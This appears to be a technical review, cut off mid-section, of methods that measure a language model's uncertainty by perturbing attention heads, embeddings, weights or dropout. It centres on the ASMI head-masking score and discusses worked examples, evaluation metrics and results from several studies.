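# Perturbing attention heads to measure a language model's uncertainty

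## What is measured and why attention is disturbed to measure it

Uncertainty estimation for language models gives each answer a score that is high when the answer is likely to be wrong. Most methods compute this score from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or from the differences between several answers to the same question. A smaller group of methods disturbs the model's attention mechanism, which carries information from earlier words to later ones, then runs the model many times and measures how much its predictions change. The most developed of these is Attention-Subnetwork Mutual Information (ASMI). Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested it on short answers from four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, a preprint by a single team at a company's research institute.

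### A stable answer and a fragile one

One of the team's test sets, BabiQA, consists of very short invented stories about people moving between rooms. In one item, John goes to the hallway, Mary goes to the bathroom, and the question is where John is. To answer, the model only has to copy a word from the story.

If several attention heads, the parallel units that do this copying, each copy "hallway", then switching off a few at random leaves others to copy the word, and the answer stays the same. If only one head copies it, the model may be just as sure of "hallway" when nothing is disturbed, but "bathroom" may become the top answer whenever that head is off. The answer is fragile in this second case. Fragility is the degree to which a prediction changes when attention is perturbed.

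Kim and colleagues describe a real case in which the undisturbed model was confidently wrong. It answered "bedroom" when the story put the person in the garden. With random sets of heads switched off, most runs still answered "bedroom", but a minority answered "garden". This case is an illustration, not statistical evidence. In the hallway example, by contrast, the disturbance would spoil a correct answer. A fragile answer can be right, so experiments are needed to test whether fragile answers are wrong more often than stable ones.

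### What happens inside the model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 36 in Qwen3-4B and 32 in Llama-2-7B. Each layer has an attention part, which contains the heads, and a feed-forward part. All four models that Kim and colleagues tested have 32 heads per layer. A head compares the current token with itself and every earlier token, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the information at those positions. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately.

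The method disturbs attention rather than another part of the model because the word "hallway" in the story can affect the answer only through attention heads. The feed-forward part processes each position separately.

Both parts add their output to a running total, the residual stream. In the notation of Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of uncertainty methods, the vector after layer ℓ is

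h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + (sum of the heads' outputs in layer ℓ) + (feed-forward output in layer ℓ).

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which can exceed 150,000 entries. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. Head masking sets a head's output to zero during a run, which removes its term from the sum without changing the trained weights. In ASMI, the unmasked model first writes an answer. Each masked run then processes that same answer with a different random set of heads masked and produces a next-token distribution at every position.

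Two numbers summarise such distributions. Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. It is the negative of the sum of each probability multiplied by its natural logarithm. If all the probability is on one token, the entropy is 0. A split of 90 to 10 between two tokens gives 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69. Sequence probability covers a whole answer, and is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. An answer of four tokens at 0.95 each has a sequence probability of 0.81. The answers that Qwen3-4B wrote for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, had a median length of eighteen tokens, and an answer of that length at 0.95 per token has a sequence probability of 0.40. Long answers therefore have lower sequence probabilities than short ones even when the model gives every token the same probability.

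### Uncertainty, confidence and correctness

We have to distinguish here between a model that is unsure, a model that gives its answer a low probability, and a model that is wrong, although in everyday speech these are much the same thing.

Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as the dispersion, or spread, of the model's predictive state. They point out that it has no ground truth, because nobody can look up how uncertain the model really was. Researchers can therefore validate an uncertainty score only against something else that people can check.

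Here, confidence means the probability that the undisturbed model assigns to its own answer. (Liang and colleagues reserve the word for something stronger, the model's belief that its answer is correct.) The standard measure is the sequence probability, usually abbreviated MSP for maximum sequence probability. The model already computes it while answering, so it is the baseline that a score requiring extra computation has to beat.

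Correctness is a property of the answer alone, namely whether it agrees with a reference. The experimenter still has to decide what counts as agreement, because "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer written differently. Kim and colleagues use AlignScore, an automatic score of how well one text supports another, and separate right answers from wrong ones with a threshold of 0.5.

The "bedroom" answer was high in confidence and incorrect, and the spread appeared only with heads masked.

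### Why one undisturbed run cannot show fragility

Two models might each have four heads that can add to the score of the word "bedroom". In the first model, each head adds 1. In the second, one head adds 4 and the other three add nothing. The residual stream receives a total of 4 in both models, and their next-token distributions are identical, so their confidence and entropy are too. Removing any one head from the first model lowers the total to 3. In the second, removing the head that adds 4 lowers the total to 0, while removing any of the other three leaves it at 4.

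Liang and colleagues prove the general version of this. The components' outputs are added into one vector, and many different sets of outputs give the same sum, so no calculation that starts from that vector or from the output probabilities can recover the individual outputs. Somebody with full access to the model could read them off in a single run, but that would not show what happens when one is missing, because later layers compute from whatever they receive and may compensate for the gap or make its effect worse. The direct way to find out is to remove the head and run the rest of the model.

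### Three ways of getting a model to vary

If one run is not enough, something has to change between runs. The most common choice is to sample several answers, letting the model pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar published in 2023, does this and then groups answers that imply each other, so that two wordings of one answer do not count as a disagreement. Sampling reveals spread already present in the output distribution, but it detects confident fragility poorly. Kim and colleagues draw the ten samples for their comparison methods at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them. If the model gives "bedroom" a probability of 0.95 and "garden" 0.05, this setting raises "bedroom" to 0.997, and all ten samples will be "bedroom" about 97% of the time.

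Rewording the input is another option. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Self-Detection that paraphrases each question five times, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Paraphrasing changes the model's internal computation, since different words produce different vectors from the first layer on. But it disturbs the whole computation at once, and a paraphrase may slightly change the question's meaning, in which case different answers are not a sign of uncertainty.

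The remaining option is to keep the question and answer fixed and alter the model's computation, either by masking attention heads or by adding noise to the weights. The experimenter knows exactly what changed and where. But the altered model is not quite the one that gave the answer, so a disagreement might reflect damage rather than uncertainty. Much of the design of these methods is aimed at keeping the disturbance small enough to rule that out.

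### Reading attention maps and intervening on heads

Reading attention weights takes less computation than disturbing them, because an ordinary run already produces each head's attention map, the set of weights it assigns to earlier tokens. Lookback Lens, one of the methods Kang and colleagues review, computes how much attention each head gives to the supplied text relative to the words the model has just written, and trains a simple classifier on those ratios to detect unsupported passages. RAUQ, another method they review, combines attention weights from selected heads with token probabilities.

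Nearly all methods in the field use a single run of the model. Liang and colleagues list 28 methods that read attention heads or feed-forward parts. Of these, 27 work this way, and the other one changes the input between runs.

An attention map shows which tokens a head attends to, but not whether the answer depends on the information it takes from them. A head may put almost all its weight on "hallway" while five other heads supply the same word, or its output may point in a direction that later layers don't use. Masking the head tests this dependence directly but requires extra runs. Attention maps alone can still be useful predictors, since a classifier needs only a correlation, but they don't measure the dependence that fragility is meant to capture.

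### Disagreement and dropout

ASMI combines two older lines of work. One concerns disagreement between versions of a model and goes back to 2011 work by Houlsby and colleagues on active learning, the problem of choosing which examples to label next. The useful examples are those on which plausible versions of the model disagree. They measured this disagreement with mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions.

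An example with four runs shows why the subtraction matters. If every run gives "bedroom" a probability of 0.75 and "garden" 0.25, the average has the same probabilities, with an entropy of 0.56. Each run also has an entropy of 0.56, so the mutual information is 0, which reflects that the runs' predictions agree. If instead three runs give "bedroom" a probability of 1 and the fourth gives "garden" a probability of 1, the average is unchanged, but each run has an entropy of 0, so the mutual information is 0.56. The entropy of the average is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. ASMI calculates the mutual information across the masked runs for each token.

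One way to get several versions of the model is to train several networks from scratch, but this takes a lot of compute. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed a method that takes much less, which is to leave dropout on at test time. Dropout was already a common training technique. It switches off random units of a network at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on a few of them. With dropout on at test time, the same input gives a different output on each run, and Gal and Ghahramani interpreted the runs as approximate samples from the range of models compatible with the training data.

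That interpretation needs further argument before it applies to head masking. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that modern language models are typically trained without dropout, so there is no reason to treat a model with a few heads masked as a draw from any such range. They use the same calculation but claim only that it measures disagreement. Whether mutual information can represent a lack of knowledge is disputed in any case.

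### The heads a model can spare

The other line of work concerns how many heads a transformer needs. Two 2019 studies, one by Michel, Levy and Neubig and the other by Voita and colleagues, found that many heads can be removed with little loss of performance. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of these studies, the loss is negligible when up to about a quarter of the heads in a layer are removed, but performance collapses beyond that. However, Zhou and colleagues reported in 2025 that a high-level behaviour can depend on a single head.

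Head masking can measure uncertainty only if some heads matter but not all are essential. If every head were essential, masking would break every run and make all answers look fragile, and if no head mattered, masking would never change an answer. ASMI removes heads to find which answers depend on them, whereas pruning studies remove them to find which heads the model can do without.

Pruning studies report performance averaged over a test set, so a few answers may change completely even when the average loss is small. ASMI is meant to detect those answers, but the pruning results do not by themselves show that many heads support a stable answer. The removed heads may have been irrelevant to that question. Both 2019 papers also came out years before Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen3, so how much masking a newer model tolerates has to be checked on that model.

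### Questions with a text and without one

Attention is the right thing to disturb only if the answer depends on it, which varies with the kind of question. A context-based question comes with a text that contains the answer. In CoQA, for example, the model reads a story about a white kitten named Cotton and has to say what colour Cotton was. For a closed-book question, the model has no such text and must answer from what it learned in training. The team's closed-book questions come from TriviaQA, such as who was the man behind The Chipmunks (David Seville).

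The same question can be of either kind. When Kim and colleagues removed the passages from the prompts for 5,000 SQuAD questions, the mean AlignScore of the answers fell from 0.867 to 0.109, so the model had relied on the passages for almost everything it got right.

For context-based questions, the heads have to fetch the answer from the context. For closed-book questions, according to the research on factual recall that Kim and colleagues draw on, much of the knowledge is stored in the feed-forward layers and the heads extract it. Masking heads would then disturb this extraction whether or not the stored knowledge is reliable. The team therefore expected head masking to find errors on context-based questions and to do worse on closed-book ones, and they included TriviaQA as a closed-book test where they expected their method to fail.

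### How to grade an uncertainty score

Suppose a model gives ten answers, three of them wrong, and a score ranks them from most to least uncertain: wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, right, right.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. For example, three wrong and seven right answers make 21 pairs. If the first wrong answer scores higher than all seven right ones, the second higher than six and the third higher than four, then 17 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. A score that carries no information about correctness gets 0.5.

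The Prediction Rejection Ratio (PRR) measures how much a user gains by discarding the most uncertain answers first. The table shows the share of the remaining answers that are correct.

| Answers rejected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This score | 70% | 78% | 75% | 86% | 83% | 80% | 100% |
| Ideal order | 70% | 78% | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random order, on average | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

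When answers are rejected in the order this score gives, an average of 87.2% of the remaining answers are right over the ten steps from 0 to 9 rejections. The average is 93.5% for the ideal order and 70% for the random order. PRR is the score's gain over random divided by the ideal order's gain over random, here 17.2/23.5, or 0.73. Ideal rejection gives a PRR of 1, and an uninformative score gives 0.

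Kang and colleagues describe PRR as running from 0 to 1, but a score that does worse than chance has a negative PRR, and their own results include one. With LLaMA-3 8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.799 and a PRR of 0.652, and the paraphrasing method Self-Detection reached 0.780 and 0.590. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Self-Detection dropped to 0.556 and 0.090. A purely passive statistic of the attention maps was near chance on both sets, with an AUROC of 0.523 on TriviaQA and 0.503 on GSM8K, where its PRR was −0.024.

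Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so a score can rank answers very well without giving the probability that any one of them is wrong. PRR values from different datasets are not comparable, so Kim and colleagues compare methods only within the same model and dataset. They compute PRR from the graded AlignScore instead of a right-or-wrong label, which gives partly supported answers partial credit.

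## Choosing what to perturb: head outputs, attention weights or model parameters

ASMI masks attention heads, but researchers have also perturbed language models at earlier points in the computation. A model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. In every layer, matrices of trained weights turn each token's current vector into a query, a key and a value for each head. The head compares queries with keys to get scores, the softmax function converts the scores into attention weights, and the head outputs the average of the values, weighted by those attention weights. Another matrix, the output projection, maps the outputs of all the heads into the residual stream.

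An experimenter can add noise to the embeddings or to the query and key matrices, drop some of the attention weights, or mask whole head outputs. This choice affects how precisely a change in the answer can be traced to a part of the model. Noise on the embeddings passes through every part of the model, so any part could have caused the change. Masking one head narrows down the cause, but it is a much cruder change than adding noise because it removes the head's whole output.

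### Noise on the token embeddings

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, add Gaussian noise to the embedding of every token in the question and in the model's finished response. The model then processes the same text again with its weights unchanged. The score of a response token x is

Pert(x) = Var[log P(x | noisy embeddings of the preceding tokens)],

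where the variance runs over 20 noisy runs and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.001. Each run gives a value for every token in the response at once, because the model predicts each token from the ones before it.

With noise this small, the log-probability is almost a linear function of the embeddings, so its variance is roughly σ² times the squared length of its gradient with respect to the embeddings. The score therefore measures how steeply the prediction changes around the actual input. Under the same approximation, the chance that the log-probability falls by at least c is Φ(−c/√Pert), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Pert is 0.01, the log-probability falls by 0.1 or more in about 16% of runs, which cuts the token's probability by at least about a tenth.

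One of the paper's examples is a puzzle about footballers who swap positions. A Llama model wrote that Claire was now the left midfielder, but she was the right midfielder. Adding noise to the embeddings lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696 and raised that of "right" from 0.222 to 0.295. The model began a later sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252, and the noise barely changed this (to 0.248). The low probability was harmless because "After" or "Now" would have worked just as well. The change under noise therefore picks out "left", whereas a score based on probability alone would flag "At" first.

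To test this more widely, Wen and colleagues collected responses that contained a reasoning error, 300 in mathematics and 300 in logic. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong sentence in each, and human checkers agreed with it on 93.9% of the 180 they inspected. In 40% of Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics responses, the first wrong sentence was among the 10% of sentences with the highest noise scores. Ranking sentences by their highest token entropy instead found it in 20%. The corresponding figures were 31% and 14% for Mistral-7B, and 33% and 23% for Qwen-2.5-7B. For Qwen, however, CCP, a method designed for checking factual claims, reached 31%, and its difference from the noise scores' 33% is within the margin of error of about 6 points.

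A second version uses the gradient of the whole response's log-probability instead of random noise. It moves every embedding entry by 0.0001 in the direction that lowers this log-probability, then scores each token by how far the token's own log-probability falls. This version found the first wrong sentence in 45% of Llama's mathematics responses. Scoring took 0.28 seconds, compared with 0.90 seconds for the 20 random runs, on responses that took 12.79 seconds to write.

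Embedding noise did much worse on factual errors. When the models wrote biographies of celebrities, the random version separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC between 0.576 and 0.675, depending on the model. A method that samples several biographies and compares them reached 0.778 to 0.887. A tiny change to the input may have no effect on a false claim that the model has learned firmly.

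A token can also be sensitive for reasons other than error. Wen and colleagues observe that sensitive tokens tend to carry information from earlier steps of the reasoning, while function words are insensitive. A correct "right midfielder" depends on the earlier swaps too, so it could also react to the noise. They therefore looked at correct sentences, regenerated each flagged one ten times, and counted how often the model went wrong at that point. For Llama on mathematics, the riskiest sentence among the top 10% went wrong 27% of the time on average with random noise and 23% with entropy, a difference smaller than the margin of error. With the calculated perturbation, the figure was 31%.

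### Noise on the query and key weights

To direct the noise at attention, an experimenter can alter the weights that produce it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, do this by replacing a trained matrix W₀ in each run with

W = W₀ + U′εᵀ.

The singular value decomposition of W₀ ranks the directions in the matrix's output by how much the matrix amplifies its input along them, and U′ contains the r′ strongest. ε is a matrix with r′ columns whose entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_q, the noise strength. Since r′ is much smaller than the rank of W₀, a run needs far fewer random numbers than W₀ has entries.

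The formula is easier to read from its effect on a token's vector h:

Wh = W₀h + U′(εᵀh).

The perturbation adds random noise to the usual result W₀h only along the r′ strongest directions. The noise along each of these directions has a standard deviation of σ_q times the length of h. Setting σ_q to 0 restores the original model.

Zhang and colleagues perturb the query and key matrices in all attention layers but leave the value matrices, output projections and feed-forward weights unchanged. In the first layer, the noise can therefore change the attention weights but not the value vectors. From the second layer on, the inputs have already changed, so the value vectors change too.

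The undisturbed model writes the solution and the noisy copies score it. For each token, TokUR computes the mutual information across the noisy copies and the average entropy of their separate predictions, then sums each over the solution. Zhang and colleagues call the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty, meaning randomness that more data would not remove, and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty, meaning doubt about the model's own parameters. These names fit only if the noisy copies represent the models compatible with the training data, but the experimenter sets the spread of the copies through σ_q, without using the training data. If they don't represent those models, the mutual information measures disagreement between slightly altered copies, as it does in ASMI.

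The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong solutions on school problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH500) and a harder mixed set (DeepScaleR). The competing methods in the last column are DeepConf and Self-Certainty, which both compute confidence from the unperturbed model's output probabilities.

| Model and problems | Disagreement | Average entropy | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
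| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 0.797 | 0.806 | 0.718 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DeepScaleR | 0.829 | 0.835 | 0.719 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.783 | 0.810 | 0.833 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.764 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepScaleR | 0.849 | 0.853 | 0.767 |

TokUR is well ahead on the two harder datasets and slightly behind on GSM8K. However, disagreement, the quantity that requires the perturbation, beats average entropy in only one of the six rows, by half a point.

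It is also unclear how much the noise contributes to the success of average entropy. If the noise is weak, the average entropy of the noisy copies should be close to the entropy of the undisturbed model. Yet on MATH500 with the 1B model, average entropy reached 0.806, while a baseline called predictive entropy reached 0.571. This gap seems more likely to come from how each method combines its token values than from the noise. For example, a sum grows with the length of the solution, so if wrong solutions are longer than right ones, a sum will rank them as more uncertain because of their length alone.

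Disagreement did better when Zhang and colleagues had the 1B model write 16 solutions to each MATH500 problem and used the scores in a vote. Voting with disagreement gave 28.3% correct answers, compared with 27.1% for average entropy. With the 8B model, the figures were 52.4% and 51.2%. Disagreement failed on factual biographies, where the half of the material with the least disagreement was 45.3% accurate, compared with 52.4% for all the material. Selecting by average entropy gave 61.5%.

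Wen and colleagues compared TokUR with embedding noise. On Llama's mathematics responses, TokUR ranked the first wrong sentence in its top 10% in 27% of responses, compared with 20% for entropy and 40% for embedding noise. They left TokUR out of their tests on two newer models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-27B, because adapting its weight noise to them would have required a lot of model-specific code.

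### Dropout on the attention weights

Dropout on attention weights acts after the softmax. At a rate of 0.1, each attention weight has a 10% chance of becoming zero in a given run. The usual implementation divides the remaining weights by 0.9, which keeps their expected sum at 1. The queries, keys and values of that layer stay the same. Each run removes a random selection of links, where a link connects one token to one earlier token in one head.

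How much attention dropout disturbs a head depends on how the head spreads its attention. If a head puts all its weight on "hallway", its output disappears in one run out of ten. If it spreads its weight evenly over 100 tokens, it loses about ten of them, and its total weight varies between runs with a standard deviation of only 3%. Attention dropout therefore disturbs heads that copy from a single position most. This could help find fragile answers in a supplied text, but it happens whether or not anyone chooses to target those heads, and the disturbance can be far stronger than a rate of 0.1 suggests.

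Many recent models come with dropout disabled. In *Distilling What Matters*, Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) turn it on. They study distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, and they want to skip training steps where the teacher is unusually uncertain and the student is not. To find those steps, they put all the model's dropout layers into training mode, set attention dropout to 0.1, run the model at least three times, and average the mutual information over the tokens, then restore the original settings. Because this activates every dropout layer, any other dropout rate in the model's configuration also takes effect, so the score may also reflect dropout outside attention.

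Sengupta and colleagues used 500 sequences and two older teachers to check that this produces a usable signal. The mean mutual information was 0.049 for GPT2-XL and 0.152 for OPT-2.7B, and no sequence had a value of zero. The probability of the top token changed by 0.07 to 0.08 on average. But mutual information is zero only when all runs give identical predictions, so any active dropout will pass this check. The check does not test whether the score is higher when the teacher is wrong.

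Their closest evidence on that point comes from a third teacher, OpenLLaMA-7B. GPT-5-Mini rated the factual accuracy of the teacher's text at 25.2 out of 100 where the rule rejected the teacher and 28.6 where it did not. Neither this difference (p = 0.06) nor the one in a second comparison (p = 0.26) was statistically significant. Sengupta and colleagues call the result suggestive and do not claim that the rule picks out less factual text. The rule also depends on the student's score, so even a clear difference would not have tested the teacher's score alone.

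*UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) uses the noise differently, to adjust attention in BERT-type classifiers, which label text instead of generating it. It runs the classifier repeatedly with dropout on, measures how much each token's embedding varies between runs, and averages this over the embedding's entries to get the token's uncertainty U. It then multiplies each attention score, before the softmax, by exp(−λU), where λ sets the strength of this adjustment. This is meant to give unstable tokens less influence while the model is still processing the text.

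The default version, however, takes U from the attending token, so all of that token's attention scores shrink by the same factor. This evens out its attention weights but does not single out unstable tokens among those it attends to. Another version takes U from the attended tokens and does treat them differently, but it sharply reduced accuracy on SQuAD 2.0, a dataset that includes unanswerable questions. Even in that version, an unstable token with a negative score gains weight, because shrinking the score brings it closer to zero.

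Hossain and colleagues evaluate their method by expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. Over three tasks, the error was 0.107 for the ordinary classifier, 0.096 for UAT-LITE with ten runs, and 0.089 for plain dropout with ten runs. Temperature scaling, which divides the final scores by one number fitted on held-out data, reached 0.037 with almost no extra computation, while UAT-LITE took 22.7 times as long as a normal run. On this evidence, feeding the uncertainty back into attention did not improve calibration over simply averaging the dropout runs. The study covers only classifiers, so it doesn't show how the method would behave in models that generate text.

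### How much dropout models tolerate

Disagreement between perturbed runs is informative only if the perturbed model still works. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (Caiado and Hahsler, 2026) tests whether models still work under dropout, using 19 models with 4 million to 355 million parameters. Each model was fine-tuned on 800 examples and tested on 200 others, with 100 dropout runs per test example.

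Half of the items came from SQuAD. Each contained a question, a passage cut to 200 characters and a proposed answer, which the model had to label right or wrong. The wrong answers came from other questions. The other half of the items came from HellaSwag, where the model had to label whether a sentence was the true continuation of an everyday scene. Correct and incorrect items were equally common, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

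Dropout at the ordinary rate of 0.1 lowered accuracy in 10 of the 19 models. A RoBERTa model already fine-tuned on SQuAD fell the most, from 0.735 to 0.497, which is no better than guessing. ALBERT fell from 0.640 to 0.489, and DeBERTa-v3-base from 0.800 to 0.700. Average accuracy across all 19 models fell by only about 1.4 points, so the average alone would have hidden these failures.

Caiado and Hahsler also raised the dropout rate separately in the attention and feed-forward parts. The table shows mean accuracy over the 19 models.

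| Attention dropout | Feed-forward dropout | SQuAD items | HellaSwag items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.804 | 0.508 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.492 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.479 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.538 | 0.494 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.497 |

The paper treats the SQuAD items as a test of memory and the HellaSwag items as a test of reasoning, and concludes that dropout damages memory but largely spares reasoning. The averages give little support to the claim about reasoning, because mean accuracy on HellaSwag was already close to guessing without dropout and had almost no room to fall. At least one model, DeBERTa-v3-small, did better, reaching 0.669 at a dropout rate of 0.1, but the averages do not show how much of that accuracy it kept under heavy dropout. The SQuAD items also do not test memory alone, because the model sees part of the passage.

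In the SQuAD column, heavy dropout in either part ruins these models' performance, with slightly more damage when it is applied to the feed-forward part. The comparison isn't fair, though, because dropping 60% of the attention weights and dropping 60% of the feed-forward units may disturb the models by different amounts.

These numbers do not apply to ASMI, which masks a few heads in one layer of a much larger model, but they show why an experimenter should check the accuracy of the perturbed runs before interpreting their disagreement. Runs that are no better than guessing can disagree a great deal because the perturbation has damaged the model. GPT-Neo-125M had the opposite problem, as its accuracy did not vary at all over the 100 runs at the 0.1 dropout rate. Either the dropout was too weak to change its decisions or the setting never took effect. In both cases, counting changed decisions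 would not find the model's errors.

### Masking whole head outputs

ASMI acts at the last point before the heads' outputs merge. The output projection multiplies each head's output by a block of weights belonging to that head and adds up the results. With masking, the attention part of a layer with 32 heads contributes

m₁o₁W₁ + m₂o₂W₂ + … + m₃₂o₃₂W₃₂

to the residual stream, where o is a head's output, W its block of weights, and m is 1 if the run keeps the head and 0 if it masks it. Kim and colleagues draw each m independently, with probability p of a 0.

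Masking head outputs leaves the attention weights in that layer unchanged, so runs differ only in which heads' outputs reach the residual stream. If the answer flips when a certain set of heads is masked, it depended on those heads' outputs. A change in the answer is harder to interpret when noise is added to the queries and keys, because the noise changes the attention weights of all the heads by an unknown amount.

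The answer may have depended on the masked heads indirectly, because the layers above receive an altered vector and compute new queries, keys and attention weights from it. A masked head may have carried the word "hallway" itself, or something that a later head needed to find the word. Masking does not affect heads in the layers below. If a single head in one of those layers had already copied the answer, masking a later layer would not show how much the answer depended on that head.

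Masking a head's output, rather than an earlier quantity, makes it possible to disable one head at a time. In Mistral-7B, four heads share each set of keys and values, so zeroing a set of values would disable all four. Working in a single layer also saves computation, because the layers below it produce the same vectors in every run and need to be computed only once. Embedding noise and TokUR change the computation from the first layer on, so every run has to start from the beginning.

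### Zeroing a head or replacing its output

Setting a head's output to zero, known as zero ablation, removes the head's average output as well as the information it found in the current text. Suppose one entry of the output is 4 for half of all inputs and 6 for the other half. Only the difference of 1 above or below the average of 5 depends on the input. The average itself is always present, and later layers were trained with it present.

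Zero ablation changes this entry by 4 or 6. The later layers then receive a total that may be unlike any that occurred in training, so training did not determine how they should process it. A wrong answer in such a run could result from this damage and have little to do with the information the head provided. The damage also differs between runs, because each run removes a different set of heads along with their constant parts, so it can add to the disagreement that ASMI measures.

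Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. In the example, the entry becomes 5, a change of only 1, and the run loses only the part of the output that depended on the input. However, the average depends on which reference inputs the experimenter chooses. It can also be a value that the head never produces, as in this example.

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with the output the same head produced on another input. The entry is then 4 or 6, both values the head really produces. But the replacement also brings in information from the other input. If the other story put John in the kitchen, a run may produce "kitchen" because the replacement supplied that word. The disagreement would then reflect both how much the answer depends on the head and how easily false information displaces the answer.

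Kim and colleagues use zero ablation, following the head-pruning studies. This suits pruning, which removes the head permanently. Mean ablation is a closer match for fragility, which concerns whether an answer depends on what a head retrieved from this text. Running ASMI with both would directly test whether the choice matters. If the two versions ranked answers in nearly the same order, losing the constant part of each head's output would matter little. If the rankings differed greatly, part of the score would come from pushing the model into unfamiliar states.

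### Leaving the remaining heads unscaled

Dropout normally scales up the remaining outputs to compensate for those it removes, but ASMI does not. At its mask rate of 0.15, a run keeps 27.2 of the 32 heads on average, and the expected contribution of the layer's attention part falls to 85% of normal. Dividing the remaining outputs by 0.85 would restore it. Kim and colleagues say they don't do this because the pruning studies did not rescale either, and because the reduction is common to all runs and so cannot by itself make them disagree.

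The argument about disagreement holds for the average reduction, but the reduction varies between runs. The number of masked heads has a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 2.0. A run that masks three heads keeps 91% of them, and a run that masks seven keeps 78%. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how many heads are masked rather than which ones. Rescaling by a fixed factor would not correct this and would make the differences between runs about 18% larger. Masking exactly five heads in every run would remove the variation in number.

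The common reduction can also affect disagreement indirectly. It weakens what attention adds in this layer but leaves everything already in the residual stream at full strength, so if "hallway" leads because of attention, its lead may shrink in all the runs. Suppose "hallway" and "bathroom" are the only two candidates, the model's final score for "hallway" is 3 higher, and the differences between masks move this gap up or down by 0.5. The probability of "hallway" then varies between 0.92 and 0.97. If the common reduction first cuts the gap to 1, the same differences between masks make the probability vary between 0.62 and 0.82, so the runs disagree more.

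To test whether this changes which answers look fragile, an experimenter could score the same answers with rescaled heads, with unscaled heads and with a fixed number of masked heads.

### The options side by side

All the options require access to the model's internals, which rules out models available only through a company's interface.

| Option | What it tests | Access needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
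| Noise on embeddings (Wen and colleagues) | Whether a token's probability survives tiny changes to the input vectors | Altered embeddings as input; gradients for the calculated push | Any part of the model may cause the change; firmly stored false facts may not react |
| Noise on query and key weights (Zhang and colleagues) | Whether the answer survives small changes in where heads look, in all layers | Trained weights and model-specific code | The chosen noise strength sets the spread; disagreement may add little to entropy |
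| Dropout on attention weights (Sengupta and colleagues) | Whether the answer survives the loss of random links between tokens | Control of the model's dropout settings | Accuracy may collapse; heads that copy from one position suffer most |
| Zeroing head outputs (Kim and colleagues) | Whether the answer needs particular heads in one layer | Code that intervenes before the output projection | Later layers may receive totals they never met in training |
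| Replacing head outputs with an average | Whether the answer needs what those heads found in this text | The same, plus reference inputs | The result depends on the reference inputs |
| Replacing head outputs with those from another input | Whether the answer survives information from a different text | The same, plus suitable other inputs | The other text may supply the new answer |

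## Turning the perturbed runs into a score

Masking heads in forty runs produces forty next-token distributions for each token of the answer. ASMI reduces them to one number by measuring how much the distributions differ at each token and averaging over the tokens. Its main variant, Sem-ASMI, also gives less weight to differences between words with similar meanings.

### The procedure

Kim and colleagues compute the score in six steps.

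1. The unmasked model writes the answer greedily, which means that it takes the likeliest token each time.
2. The layers below the chosen one process the question and the finished answer together, and the program stores the resulting vector for every token.
3. For each run, the program draws a new mask, which stays the same for the whole text.
4. Starting from the stored vectors, the chosen layer and all the layers above it process the text with the mask in place. This gives a distribution for each token of the answer, based on the tokens before it.
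5. The program computes the mutual information across the runs for each token. In Sem-ASMI, it also multiplies this by a weight.
6. The average of the token scores is the score of the answer.

Reusing the vectors stored in step 2 saves more than half of the computation. At the team's usual setting of 40 runs, the program computes the first 22 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers once and the other 14 layers 40 times. This takes about 16 times as much computation as one unmasked pass over the answer, compared with 40 times if every run started from the first layer. The program needs no extra copies of the model, because the runs differ only in a list of 32 zeros and ones.

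All the runs score the same answer so that the program can compare their predictions token by token. If each masked run generated its own answer, one might begin with "The" and another with "Denver", and their second tokens would continue different sentences.

The drawback is that a run cannot continue from a token that differs from the original answer. Suppose the answer is "Denver Broncos" and one masked run gives "Carolina" a higher probability than "Denver" (treating each name as one token). The program still feeds "Denver" into that run, which makes "Broncos" the obvious next word. The runs therefore differ only at "Denver", even though the whole answer depended on that token.

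### Disagreement at one token

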